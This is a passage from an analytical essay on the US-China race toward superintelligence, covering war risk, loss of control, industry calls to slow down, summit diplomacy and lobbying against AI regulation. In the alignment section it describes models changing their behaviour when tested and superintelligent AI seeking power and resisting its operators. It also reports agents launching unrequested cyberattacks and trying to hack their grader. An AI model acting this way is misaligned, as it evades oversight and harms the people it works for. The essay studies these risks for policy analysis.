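In their view, the leader can avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do, don't know how close the leader is, or expect to win themselves. None of these would help the United States much. There is no need to race rivals who don't understand superintelligence, because they aren't racing to build it. Huge data centres make it hard to hide how close the leader is. And a rival will expect to win only if the race is close, which leaves the leader no time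 for caution. Better security doesn't solve the problem either, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing the leader's work has a stronger reason to attack.

War could also start by mistake. AI speeds up fighting and gives leaders less time to think. A weaker state might let a computer decide when to launch its nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "Dead Hand" system. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might go to war expecting to win, and one might not know that the other had already hacked its weapons.

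Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop an AI programme, and it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over data centres that seem to be doing harmless work. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from superintelligence. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and leaders who wrongly fear a first strike can still be quick to attack. The danger is therefore greatest late in a race, when the leading country's AI is visibly improving itself and nobody can dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

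### How people could lose control

Developers train AI partly by rewarding the behaviour they want. The reward only approximates that behaviour, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Even when a system behaves well, its developers usually don't know why, because many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. A system might therefore act very differently once people start using it. Researchers call the task of making AI pursue the intended goals "alignment".

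Testing doesn't fully solve the problem, because the best models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals could be extremely dangerous without being hostile. It could achieve almost any goal more easily if it had more resources and wasn't switched off, so it would have reason to seek power and resist its operators. Stephen Hawking compared humanity's position to that of ants whose anthill is in a valley that engineers want to flood for a hydroelectric dam.

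Nobody knows how likely this is. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of the AI researchers surveyed saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence the same year, found it hard to be very confident either way about whether such AI would threaten humanity's existence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to show how racing adds to the danger. At any time, developers can safely handle AI systems only up to some limit of capability. Safety research raises this limit, while ordinary AI research raises the capability of the best systems. Tests can show developers that they are about to cross the limit, but this helps only if they are willing to stop, and a country determined to win is unwilling to stop.

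The model also helps answer the claim that safety research needs powerful AI. If a race doubles the speed of progress, researchers get each new generation of AI sooner, but they have half as long to study it or use its help before the next one replaces it. They will therefore probably have learned less by the time AI reaches any given level of capability.

Even perfectly obedient AI would leave other dangers. A small group could use it to seize power, or fear of it could start a war. Rapid changes could pile up until society broke down, or competition could lead people to hand more and more decisions to machines. Preventing these outcomes takes laws, treaties and public debate, which faster computers can't speed up much.

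### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the beliefs that make winning seem so valuable also make racing especially dangerous. They begin with the assumption that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. To provide that advantage, it would have to defeat every other country's army and AI. If AI improved gradually, rivals would have time to catch up, steal the technology or attack. A decisive advantage is therefore most likely if AI improves very suddenly.

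But developers are also most likely to lose control when AI improves suddenly, because methods that worked on one system may fail on a far more capable one, and nobody has time to invent new ones. If they did lose control, their own country would face a system that could defeat any army. The assumption that makes victory attractive, if true, therefore also makes loss of control more likely and more harmful.

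An AI that could overpower foreign states would also give the few people who controlled it enormous power over their fellow citizens. Whether they belonged to a company, a government project or part of the security services, they would find it much easier to carry out a coup. A race would require them to work fast and in secret, without public input. The United States might therefore lose its own democracy even if it defeated Chinese authoritarianism.

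This argument works only against people who expect superintelligence to be decisive. It doesn't count against David Sacks's wish for the world to run on American technology, because he can want that without believing in a sudden leap. A middle position is that a lead of two or three years would bring great military power through steady progress. Katzke and Futerman reply that rivals would see this coming and would steal the technology or intervene. That is plausible, but it assumes that rivals would be able and willing to do so.

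### How much trust restraint needs

If racing is so dangerous, two well-informed governments should both prefer mutual restraint. They would then be in a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a "trust dilemma", and each would race only because it feared that the other would. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same conclusion by starting with a prisoner's dilemma and changing its payoffs step by step:

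| What the payoffs take into account | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| The dangers when both race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubts that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The benefits of deterrence and cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes. In the first three rows, a country never does worse by racing than by holding back, whatever its rival does. Only the last row makes the game a stag hunt, so the conclusion seems to depend on governments being able to cooperate. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum may have understated their case. A country that races alone can also lose control of its AI, and if that lowers the value of racing alone below 3, the third row is a stag hunt too.

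In a stag hunt, a government doesn't have to be sure that its rival will cooperate. Katzke and Futerman give mutual restraint a value of 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*),

or when *p* is above one in nine. With the last row of the table, *p* must be above one in three. But in the stag hunt among the earlier invented examples, where the dangers were smaller, a government would need to be at least 71% sure. Imperfect inspections are therefore good enough for governments that are very afraid of a race, but not for those that are only somewhat worried.

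Papers that reach similar conclusions here are not fully independent evidence. Dung is an author of *Against racing to AGI* and the paper on the three dangers, and he worked on the model by Roussel and colleagues.

### What a lead is good for

Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion from the danger of losing control. He wanted the United States to have a lead that it could "cash in" for more time on safety. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives his argument some support, since the leading team in it can be careful without losing the race only when the next team is well behind.

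A lead in the race makes people safer only if the leader uses some of it to make its systems safer. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumed the American government would care enough about safety to do so. A government can't consistently insist on the largest possible lead and also say that the lead makes racing safe. If it never delays a system to test or fix it, a two-year lead protects against loss of control no better than a two-week lead.

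Another reply is that holding back would let someone less careful build superintelligence first. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the US government is about to build a superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the government holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate the world. A government that cares above all about national survival will go ahead. Katzke and Futerman accept this reasoning, but they think an agreement could make a Chinese superintelligence much less likely.

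The result also depends on the United States being careful. If haste raised the American risk from 10% to 25%, holding back would be safer. An American government that took no more care than China could still have a reason to prefer an American victory, because it trusted American values more, but that would not reduce the chance that both countries lose control.

Nuclear deterrence doesn't depend on the caution of the country leading the AI race. If nuclear weapons still protect China when the United States has superintelligence, China has less reason to attack first. But winning the race is then worth much less to the United States, because it can't dominate a country that can still destroy its cities.

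Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang and Eric Schmidt, who chaired the security commission of 2021, have proposed another kind of deterrence, called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Each power would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to build superintelligence, first with spies and hackers and, as a last resort, with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it might buy time but are unsure whether to recommend it. Better methods could eventually let developers do without the giant data centres that make easy targets, and if AI made computers very hard to hack, missiles would be the only means of sabotage left.

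The hardest objection for critics of racing to answer is that nobody could check whether a rival was keeping an agreement. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because an inspection thorough enough to prove that a country isn't cheating often reveals other military secrets. Inspection is easiest when a technology's military and civilian uses look different and when neither the army nor the economy depends on it. Katzke and Futerman admit that AI in general meets neither condition, but think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need enormous data centres and nobody would be using the system yet.

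Events have weakened this argument since it was made in 2024. The companies that now use AI to help build its successors also sell chatbots and programming tools, so an inspector might struggle to tell an attempt to build superintelligence from work on their next commercial product.

Countries can cooperate in some ways without inspectors, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent people from using nuclear weapons without permission. Rendall and colleagues suggest that governments could share methods of aligning AI for the same reason, though some of those methods might also make a rival's AI more useful.

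A country in the lead that never slows down can still defend its pace by citing deterrence and the difficulty of verifying agreements. Those are reasons not to fall far behind, but they don't show that a country already ahead should go faster.

### The industry asks for brakes

More than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter released on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they called for an international effort so that people could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee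 Open Letter*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had also endorsed the letter as companies.

Every company thought it would lose too much by slowing down alone. If the signatories meant what they wrote, they were in a stag hunt, in which each company would want to stop if all the others did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a different problem, because in a prisoner's dilemma each company would want to keep going even if all the others stopped.

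In September, Amodei went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow down now. He was worried about the speed of recent progress and about an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

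In 2023 he had seen little point in slowing down, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now called the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought that even an extra year or two could make a serious accident much less likely. This weakens one of the main arguments for speed, that safety researchers need powerful AI to study, since the head of a leading AI company believes they already have it.

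Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators much the same access as employees, as some banks do with government supervisors. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
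3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

Several rivals supported him. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. Musk wrote, "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also backed him. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. The companies were also still raising money to grow. Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

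Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, set out different priorities in August, a month before Amodei's essay. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Some of his employees had signed the July letter.

Trump refused to slow down, and Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese side also dismissed Amodei's plan, calling it a "Cold War playbook". He quotes the Global Times, a state-run Chinese newspaper, accusing Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. The charge has some basis, because Amodei's plan would require China to accept limits on AI while export controls kept it short of computing power.

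In November, Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. The laws would also set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would slow frontier progress more generally. Anthropic had already begun working with evaluators, and Amodei noted that a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Evaluators don't slow development themselves, but they can make a promise to slow down believable.

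thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees a contradiction in Anthropic's strategy. Amodei wants his company to lead a "race to the top", in which others copy its safety practices, but a company that stays in front also pushes its rivals to build more powerful AI. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field. He also accepts that a company can set an example from behind, though he thinks it has less influence there. Like the United States, Anthropic has to decide how much of its lead it is willing to spend.

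### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments took a small step in 2024, when Xi and Biden agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start official talks on AI. The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reported that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wanted to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other groups outside government control.

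When Xi visited Washington in September, he and Trump agreed to hold the talks by November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their armed forces would also sign an agreement on crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Bessent suggested that the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons, Yeni Şafak reported in *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry welcomed the talks but wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI.

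The agreement did not make clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House said the two governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Trump uses the term so broadly that the talks could be about almost any kind of AI.

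Trump also made clear that he had not agreed to slow down. As Xi's visit ended, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and was at least a year ahead, perhaps a year and a half. By that estimate, the country could spend six months on safety and still be in front. Trump treated the lead as a reason not to slow down or share technology. Independent tests suggest a smaller lead, which would leave less time for safety work. But as long as American policy is not to slow down, nobody can defend the race by saying that the lead gives the country time for caution.

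Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for their third summit of the year. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had also discussed superintelligence, but did not define the term. Just before the meeting, Washington tightened its limits on chip exports to China.

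In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Trump told the wider gathering of Pacific leaders that AI was almost entirely good but had some dangers that required care, and again rejected "globalist" regulation. The Brazilian magazine Veja reported in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* that the details of the incident channel were still unsettled two months after the Washington summit.

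### Whether China would cooperate

Xi made agreements about AI with Trump at three summits in 2026, so it isn't literally true that China will never cooperate, though supporters of a race often say so. But neither side gave up much in these agreements. A hotline can stop an accident from turning into a war without ending a race. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963 and went on building nuclear weapons for decades.

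The events of 2026 hardly tested the more important question of whether China would accept limits on its most powerful AI. Trump ruled out slowing down, so Xi never had to say whether China would slow down too. The Global Times rejected a plan that included keeping chips from China, but that is little evidence of how Beijing would respond to more equal terms. China might refuse those too, or accept them and cheat.

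Trump gave another reason for suspicion when he said that the Chinese "want to stop our progress because we're leading". He may be right that China would gain from an American slowdown. But that would also give Beijing a selfish reason to accept limits on both sides, and an agreement that serves both countries' interests doesn't need much goodwill. It would be hard to keep China interested if it caught up. An offer to admit outside evaluators to the leading AI companies of both countries would test China's intentions, but none of the three summits produced one.

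## Who promotes the race framing, and its effect on regulation

Politicians promote the race framing, and so do companies that build AI, invest in it or sell it to armed forces. These companies have used it since at least 2017, often while asking the government for money or lighter rules. In 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, found that the framing's loudest supporters came mainly from technology companies and the American defence establishment.

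The main study of this lobbying is *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. They traced what companies said about China in places such as advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, and what those companies wanted from the government, including export controls, military contracts and weaker regulation. They also compared how the companies described China with Chinese policy. Liu covered much of this material in Transformer, which Hashim edits.

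Cases like these can show that companies use the race framing when it suits them, but determining how often the argument works would require a comparison with similar campaigns that never mentioned China.

### From Facebook to OpenAI

In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Liu cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

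Mark Zuckerberg used a similar argument on 10 April 2018, when senators questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He described Chinese technology companies as "a real strategic and competitive threat" and warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make Americans fall behind. According to Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Zuckerberg's notes for the hearing also included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

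Defence contractors wanted the government to spend more. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill, arguing that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed it anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models instead of the riskiest uses, and he did not mention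 China.

OpenAI relied heavily on the race argument in March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. The company mentioned China more than 30 times and linked every proposal to the rivalry, including faster construction of data centres, more use of AI by government and looser copyright limits on training data. It also warned that state AI laws could undermine national security and offered a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked Washington to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wanted the government to remove obstacles to rapid deployment, but also to develop the ability to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

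The White House included several of OpenAI's ideas in the final plan. OpenAI may have influenced the plan, but the administration had started to deregulate before the company sent its proposals.

### What Leading the Future spent

In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund, or super PAC, that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It promised to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that would help China gain the upper hand in AI. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, has opposed state AI rules and urged Congress to override them, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry's Dark Money*.

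Voters were not the main audience for the China argument. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that the super PAC's advertisements would discuss subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, and might never mention AI. The group's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, talked about winning the race against China when he explained what it wanted from policymakers.

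By 20 October 2026, the fund and its affiliates had reported spending about $26 million on primaries and $8 million on general elections, according to a CNBC count summarised in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. After the election, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* put the total at at least $54 million. The later figure also covers the last two weeks of the campaign and may include state races, such as Florida's contest for governor, on which the fund spent more than $2 million.

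More than $8 million went towards defeating Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules, spent about $15 million to help him. He lost the Democratic primary in June by 39% to 35%. OpenAI employees then objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a further donation of $25 million. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Building the Future, a closely linked fund, spent $4.8 million on South Carolina's Senate race and that its candidate lost.

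Voters elected 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future supported, but many of these candidates ran in safe seats, so the figure is weak evidence of influence. Candidates also did not always agree with the fund on regulation. Byron Donalds, whom it supported for governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI regulation.

Public First spent even more, over $63 million by its own account, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First's affiliate, Public First Action, though Anthropic barred the use of its donations on elections. Anthropic also wants the United States to stay ahead of China, so a company can use the race framing and still fund a campaign for stricter rules.

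Leading the Future may need fewer victories than its rival. As Hunt pointed out after the election, AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so stopping a bill requires persuading far fewer people than passing one.

### Attempts to override state laws

Much of this lobbying concerns preemption, the use of federal law to override state law. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so states have written their own. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. With that many laws passed in a year, it is hard to argue that the race framing has stopped AI regulation in the United States.

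In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Supporters warned that without the ban, the United States would lose the race to China. Senator Ted Cruz held a hearing that month called "Winning the AI Race" and argued that Americans should beat China through innovation instead of burdening developers with European-style rules. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). By November, Republicans in Congress were trying again to block state AI laws, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025).

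| Date | Attempt | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI laws | The Senate removed it in July 2025 |
| December 2025 | Executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws and denying some broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones | No court ruling on whether federal power reaches this far |
| March 2026 | White House framework for a "minimally burdensome" national law | Congress has not enacted it |
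| June 2026 | Bipartisan House draft with a three-year override | 203 state lawmakers opposed a three-year freeze, and the sponsors introduced a new bill in July |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission proposal to treat some state laws as already overridden | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | One sponsor is rewriting it to let stricter state laws stand |

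Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte has not agreed to her changes. Her version would let states set stricter rules than federal law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, so a bill that simply overrides state laws is unlikely to pass.

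The administration has still influenced some states without a new law. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill from Doug Fiefia, a Republican. The bill would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator in a primary and plans to introduce the bill again. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court ruled. EPIC, a privacy group, says the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase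 State AI Laws* (2026).

Companies have reasons unrelated to China for wanting a single national law. Matt Schruers, the head of the trade group, told a panel in December that states might define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules would be hardest on small businesses. But a strict national law would solve that problem as well as a weak one. Alan Butler, the head of the privacy group, suggested on the same panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The race framing gives a reason to make the national rules light, which the case for uniformity alone does not.

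### Mutually assured deregulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" to describe the willingness to give up safety rules for speed. Its supporters believe that every month gained does more for national security than oversight could, and they plan to write the rules after winning the race.

If American leaders loosen their AI rules because they fear China, Chinese leaders have a reason to loosen theirs. Each country can then cite the other's haste as proof that caution is too risky. Abiri calls the result "mutually assured deregulation", after the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

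Abiri argues that giving up safety rules to develop AI faster makes sense only if a temporary gain in speed produces a lasting lead, if the rules slow development enough to matter, and if coming first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. Abiri rejects all three assumptions.

He cites a popular ranking of chatbots in which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Independent tests suggest a lead of six to eight months, but even that is a short lead in return for permanently weaker rules. Someone who expects AI to start improving itself would answer that a few months could be enough.

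Abiri argues that clear requirements can help companies by reducing uncertainty about what the law will require. But he notes that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, which may not be a good guide to AI. Rules also differ in how much they slow companies down. Publishing a safety plan might take a company a few weeks, while waiting for a licence could take much longer. Repealing a rule that causes little delay gains almost no speed, so there is a real trade-off between regulation and speed only for rules that cause long delays.

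Abiri thinks the race leaves both countries less secure. He starts with cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation, which he thinks only regulation can limit. Later, he expects AI to help small groups design and spread biological weapons unless governments screen DNA orders and test models for dangerous abilities. In the long run, countries that rush could deploy AGI they can't control. Any of this could happen without a rival winning the race, and rules against these dangers protect a country even if it comes second.

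The Chinese half of the argument has less evidence. Abiri's best example is China's 2023 rules on generative AI. The final version dropped the draft's requirement that companies obtain a licence before releasing any such service. But China kept its censorship rules, mandatory security assessments and a requirement to register algorithms, so the retreat was limited. The government may also have wanted economic growth more than victory over the United States. Abiri admits that China's policymaking is opaque and that the evidence about its motives is circumstantial.

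A story in Transformer suggests that American talk of a race can affect the debate in China. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails.

### Securitisation and the language of threat

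In international relations, securitisation means treating an issue as a security emergency so that ordinary debate is set aside. Ole Wæver and colleagues in Copenhagen developed the idea in the 1990s. In their account, someone presents an issue as a threat to survival, and if the audience accepts this, the government can take steps that would normally need much more argument. This changes how people are allowed to discuss the issue, whether the threat is real or imaginary.

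For example, whether AI companies should pay for the books they train on is normally a copyright dispute between those companies and authors. After OpenAI presented it as part of the struggle with China, an author who wanted payment could look like an obstacle to national security. Abiri argues that the race framing does the same to safety rules, turning them from questions with several reasonable answers into tests of patriotism. Sacks told Liu it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word "China" to anything would get it done.

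The Senate's 99–1 vote shows that the audience doesn't always accept the argument. Trump's executive order five months later is closer to Wæver's description, because he used his own powers to pursue what the Senate had refused. Even so, states and privacy groups have kept contesting the order by ordinary means.

Treating AI as a security matter can increase regulation as well as reduce it. The Internet Governance Project (2026) argues that the race framing encourages the government to shut foreigners out of the market and even to review and license American AI. The framing can also bring companies government support. The AI Now Institute describes a shift from using the race to resist regulation towards using it to justify industrial policy, including help for domestic data centres and controls on chip exports.

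In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), McInerney argues that another reason the rhetoric of an AI arms race is persuasive is that it is racialised. It borrows from the idea of a "clash of civilizations", in which East and West are separate cultures bound to be enemies, so cooperation seems unnatural. It also revives the "Yellow Peril", an old European and American fear of being overrun or controlled by Asian people. A newer version, techno-Orientalism, imagines Asians as technologically advanced but less than fully human. McInerney recommends ways for policymakers and journalists to avoid this language.

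Her study interprets rhetoric, so it can't measure how many supporters of the race are prejudiced. A warning about the Chinese government can be accurate even if it echoes an old prejudice. The echo matters most when people treat a whole population as the threat. An argument about what the Communist Party could do with military AI should be just as convincing when applied to any other dictatorship with the same technology, and if it isn't, it relies on something besides the evidence.

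### What a speaker's motives can prove

AI companies benefit from the race framing, which is a reason to check their claims about China but does not show whether those claims are true. Determining that requires evidence about Chinese policy and Chinese models.

Nvidia and Anthropic both use the race framing, but to support opposite policies on selling chips to China, which complicates the question of motive. Each company's position suits its own interests, since allowing sales would bring Nvidia more customers and restricting them would leave Anthropic with weaker competitors. Because the framing can support either policy, it can't by itself explain why a government chooses one.

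Access to the president may explain more. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had to lobby Trump personally before he dropped a ban on selling the H20, a less powerful chip, to China. Huang also lobbied for months before Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Rendall and colleagues take the H200 decision as a sign that even the American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

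Some officials believed in the race without an obvious commercial reason. When Axios interviewed senior members of the Biden administration in January 2025, every conversation came back to China. Amadori and colleagues quote the reporters as saying the officials were "unusually blunt in private" about it. The officials would have had little reason to repeat the argument in private if they were using it only for show. Jason Matheny, one of the people behind the chip controls, had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford.

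Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, also shaped the debate. It funded CSET and RAND, which both influenced the Biden administration's thinking, and a programme that placed AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies. It had given OpenAI $30 million and had close links with Anthropic. But the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer, which published Liu's criticism of the race framing and disclosed the connection. Dismissing arguments because of their funding would therefore mean dismissing both sides.

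Trump's advisers had closer ties to business. David Sacks had invested in several AI companies, Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had worked for Scale AI. These ties give them a possible motive for promoting the race framing, but they may also have gone into the technology business because they already believed in the technology.

### Cause or decoration

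Companies and officials may use the race framing to defend a policy they would have chosen anyway. Boine, in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, argues that such stories are central drivers of AI law rather than decoration, because they determine what lawmakers think a rule should cover. That is plausible, but finding a story in a speech is not enough to show that it changed a particular decision.

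Good evidence that the race framing affects regulation would include records of officials changing their minds after someone made the argument about China. Comparing similar bills in places where lobbyists did and didn't use the argument would also help. Timing can rule out some explanations. If an official follows the framing at the expense of donors or political allies, the framing is probably more than an excuse.

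By these tests, the chip controls are the clearest case of the framing causing a policy. The Biden administration restricted a profitable export by some of America's largest companies, and its officials gave the same reasons in public and in private. Later restrictions were expected to cost Nvidia $8 billion in sales in one quarter. In November 2026, the House leaders of both parties supported adding further chip limits to the annual defence bill, despite Nvidia's lobbying.

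The race framing seems to have been a justification for repealing Biden's executive order on AI more than a cause of the repeal. Sacks cited DeepSeek's R1 in defence of the repeal, but Trump had promised it during his campaign and R1 came out the day it happened, so the model can't have been the reason. Republicans who dislike regulation in general would probably have opposed AI rules even without a Chinese rival, though the rivalry gave them a better argument.

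The attempt to ban state AI laws shows that the race argument can fail even with powerful backers. The next Congress may show whether supporters of regulation can use it too. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus that wants to limit AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. If they pass strict safety rules while still talking about beating China, it will be harder to claim that the race framing leads to deregulation.

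## Allies and countries outside both camps

Americans who dislike their country's AI policy can vote for someone else, but most of the people the race affects can't. China has about 1.4 billion people and the United States about 340 million, together roughly a fifth of the world's 8.2 billion. The other four-fifths vote in neither country, and neither government could hold a vote among them. Chinese citizens can't vote their national leaders out either, so only American voters, who live in a country with about 4% of the world's people, can remove one of the two governments.

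António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). For now, most people can influence the race only through their own government, and how much influence that government has depends on what it can offer Washington or Beijing. Both powers have been recruiting partners. Kapoor and Saad think that because so much AI development happens in two countries, states were always likely to form AI blocs, aligning their supply chains, standards or policies around one of the two.

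### What Washington offers

The main American coalition is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. It aims to secure everything AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, and to reduce dependence on China. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). They include India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the European Union. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* explains that the founding declaration is not a treaty and does not appear to be binding. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, takes part but has not signed.

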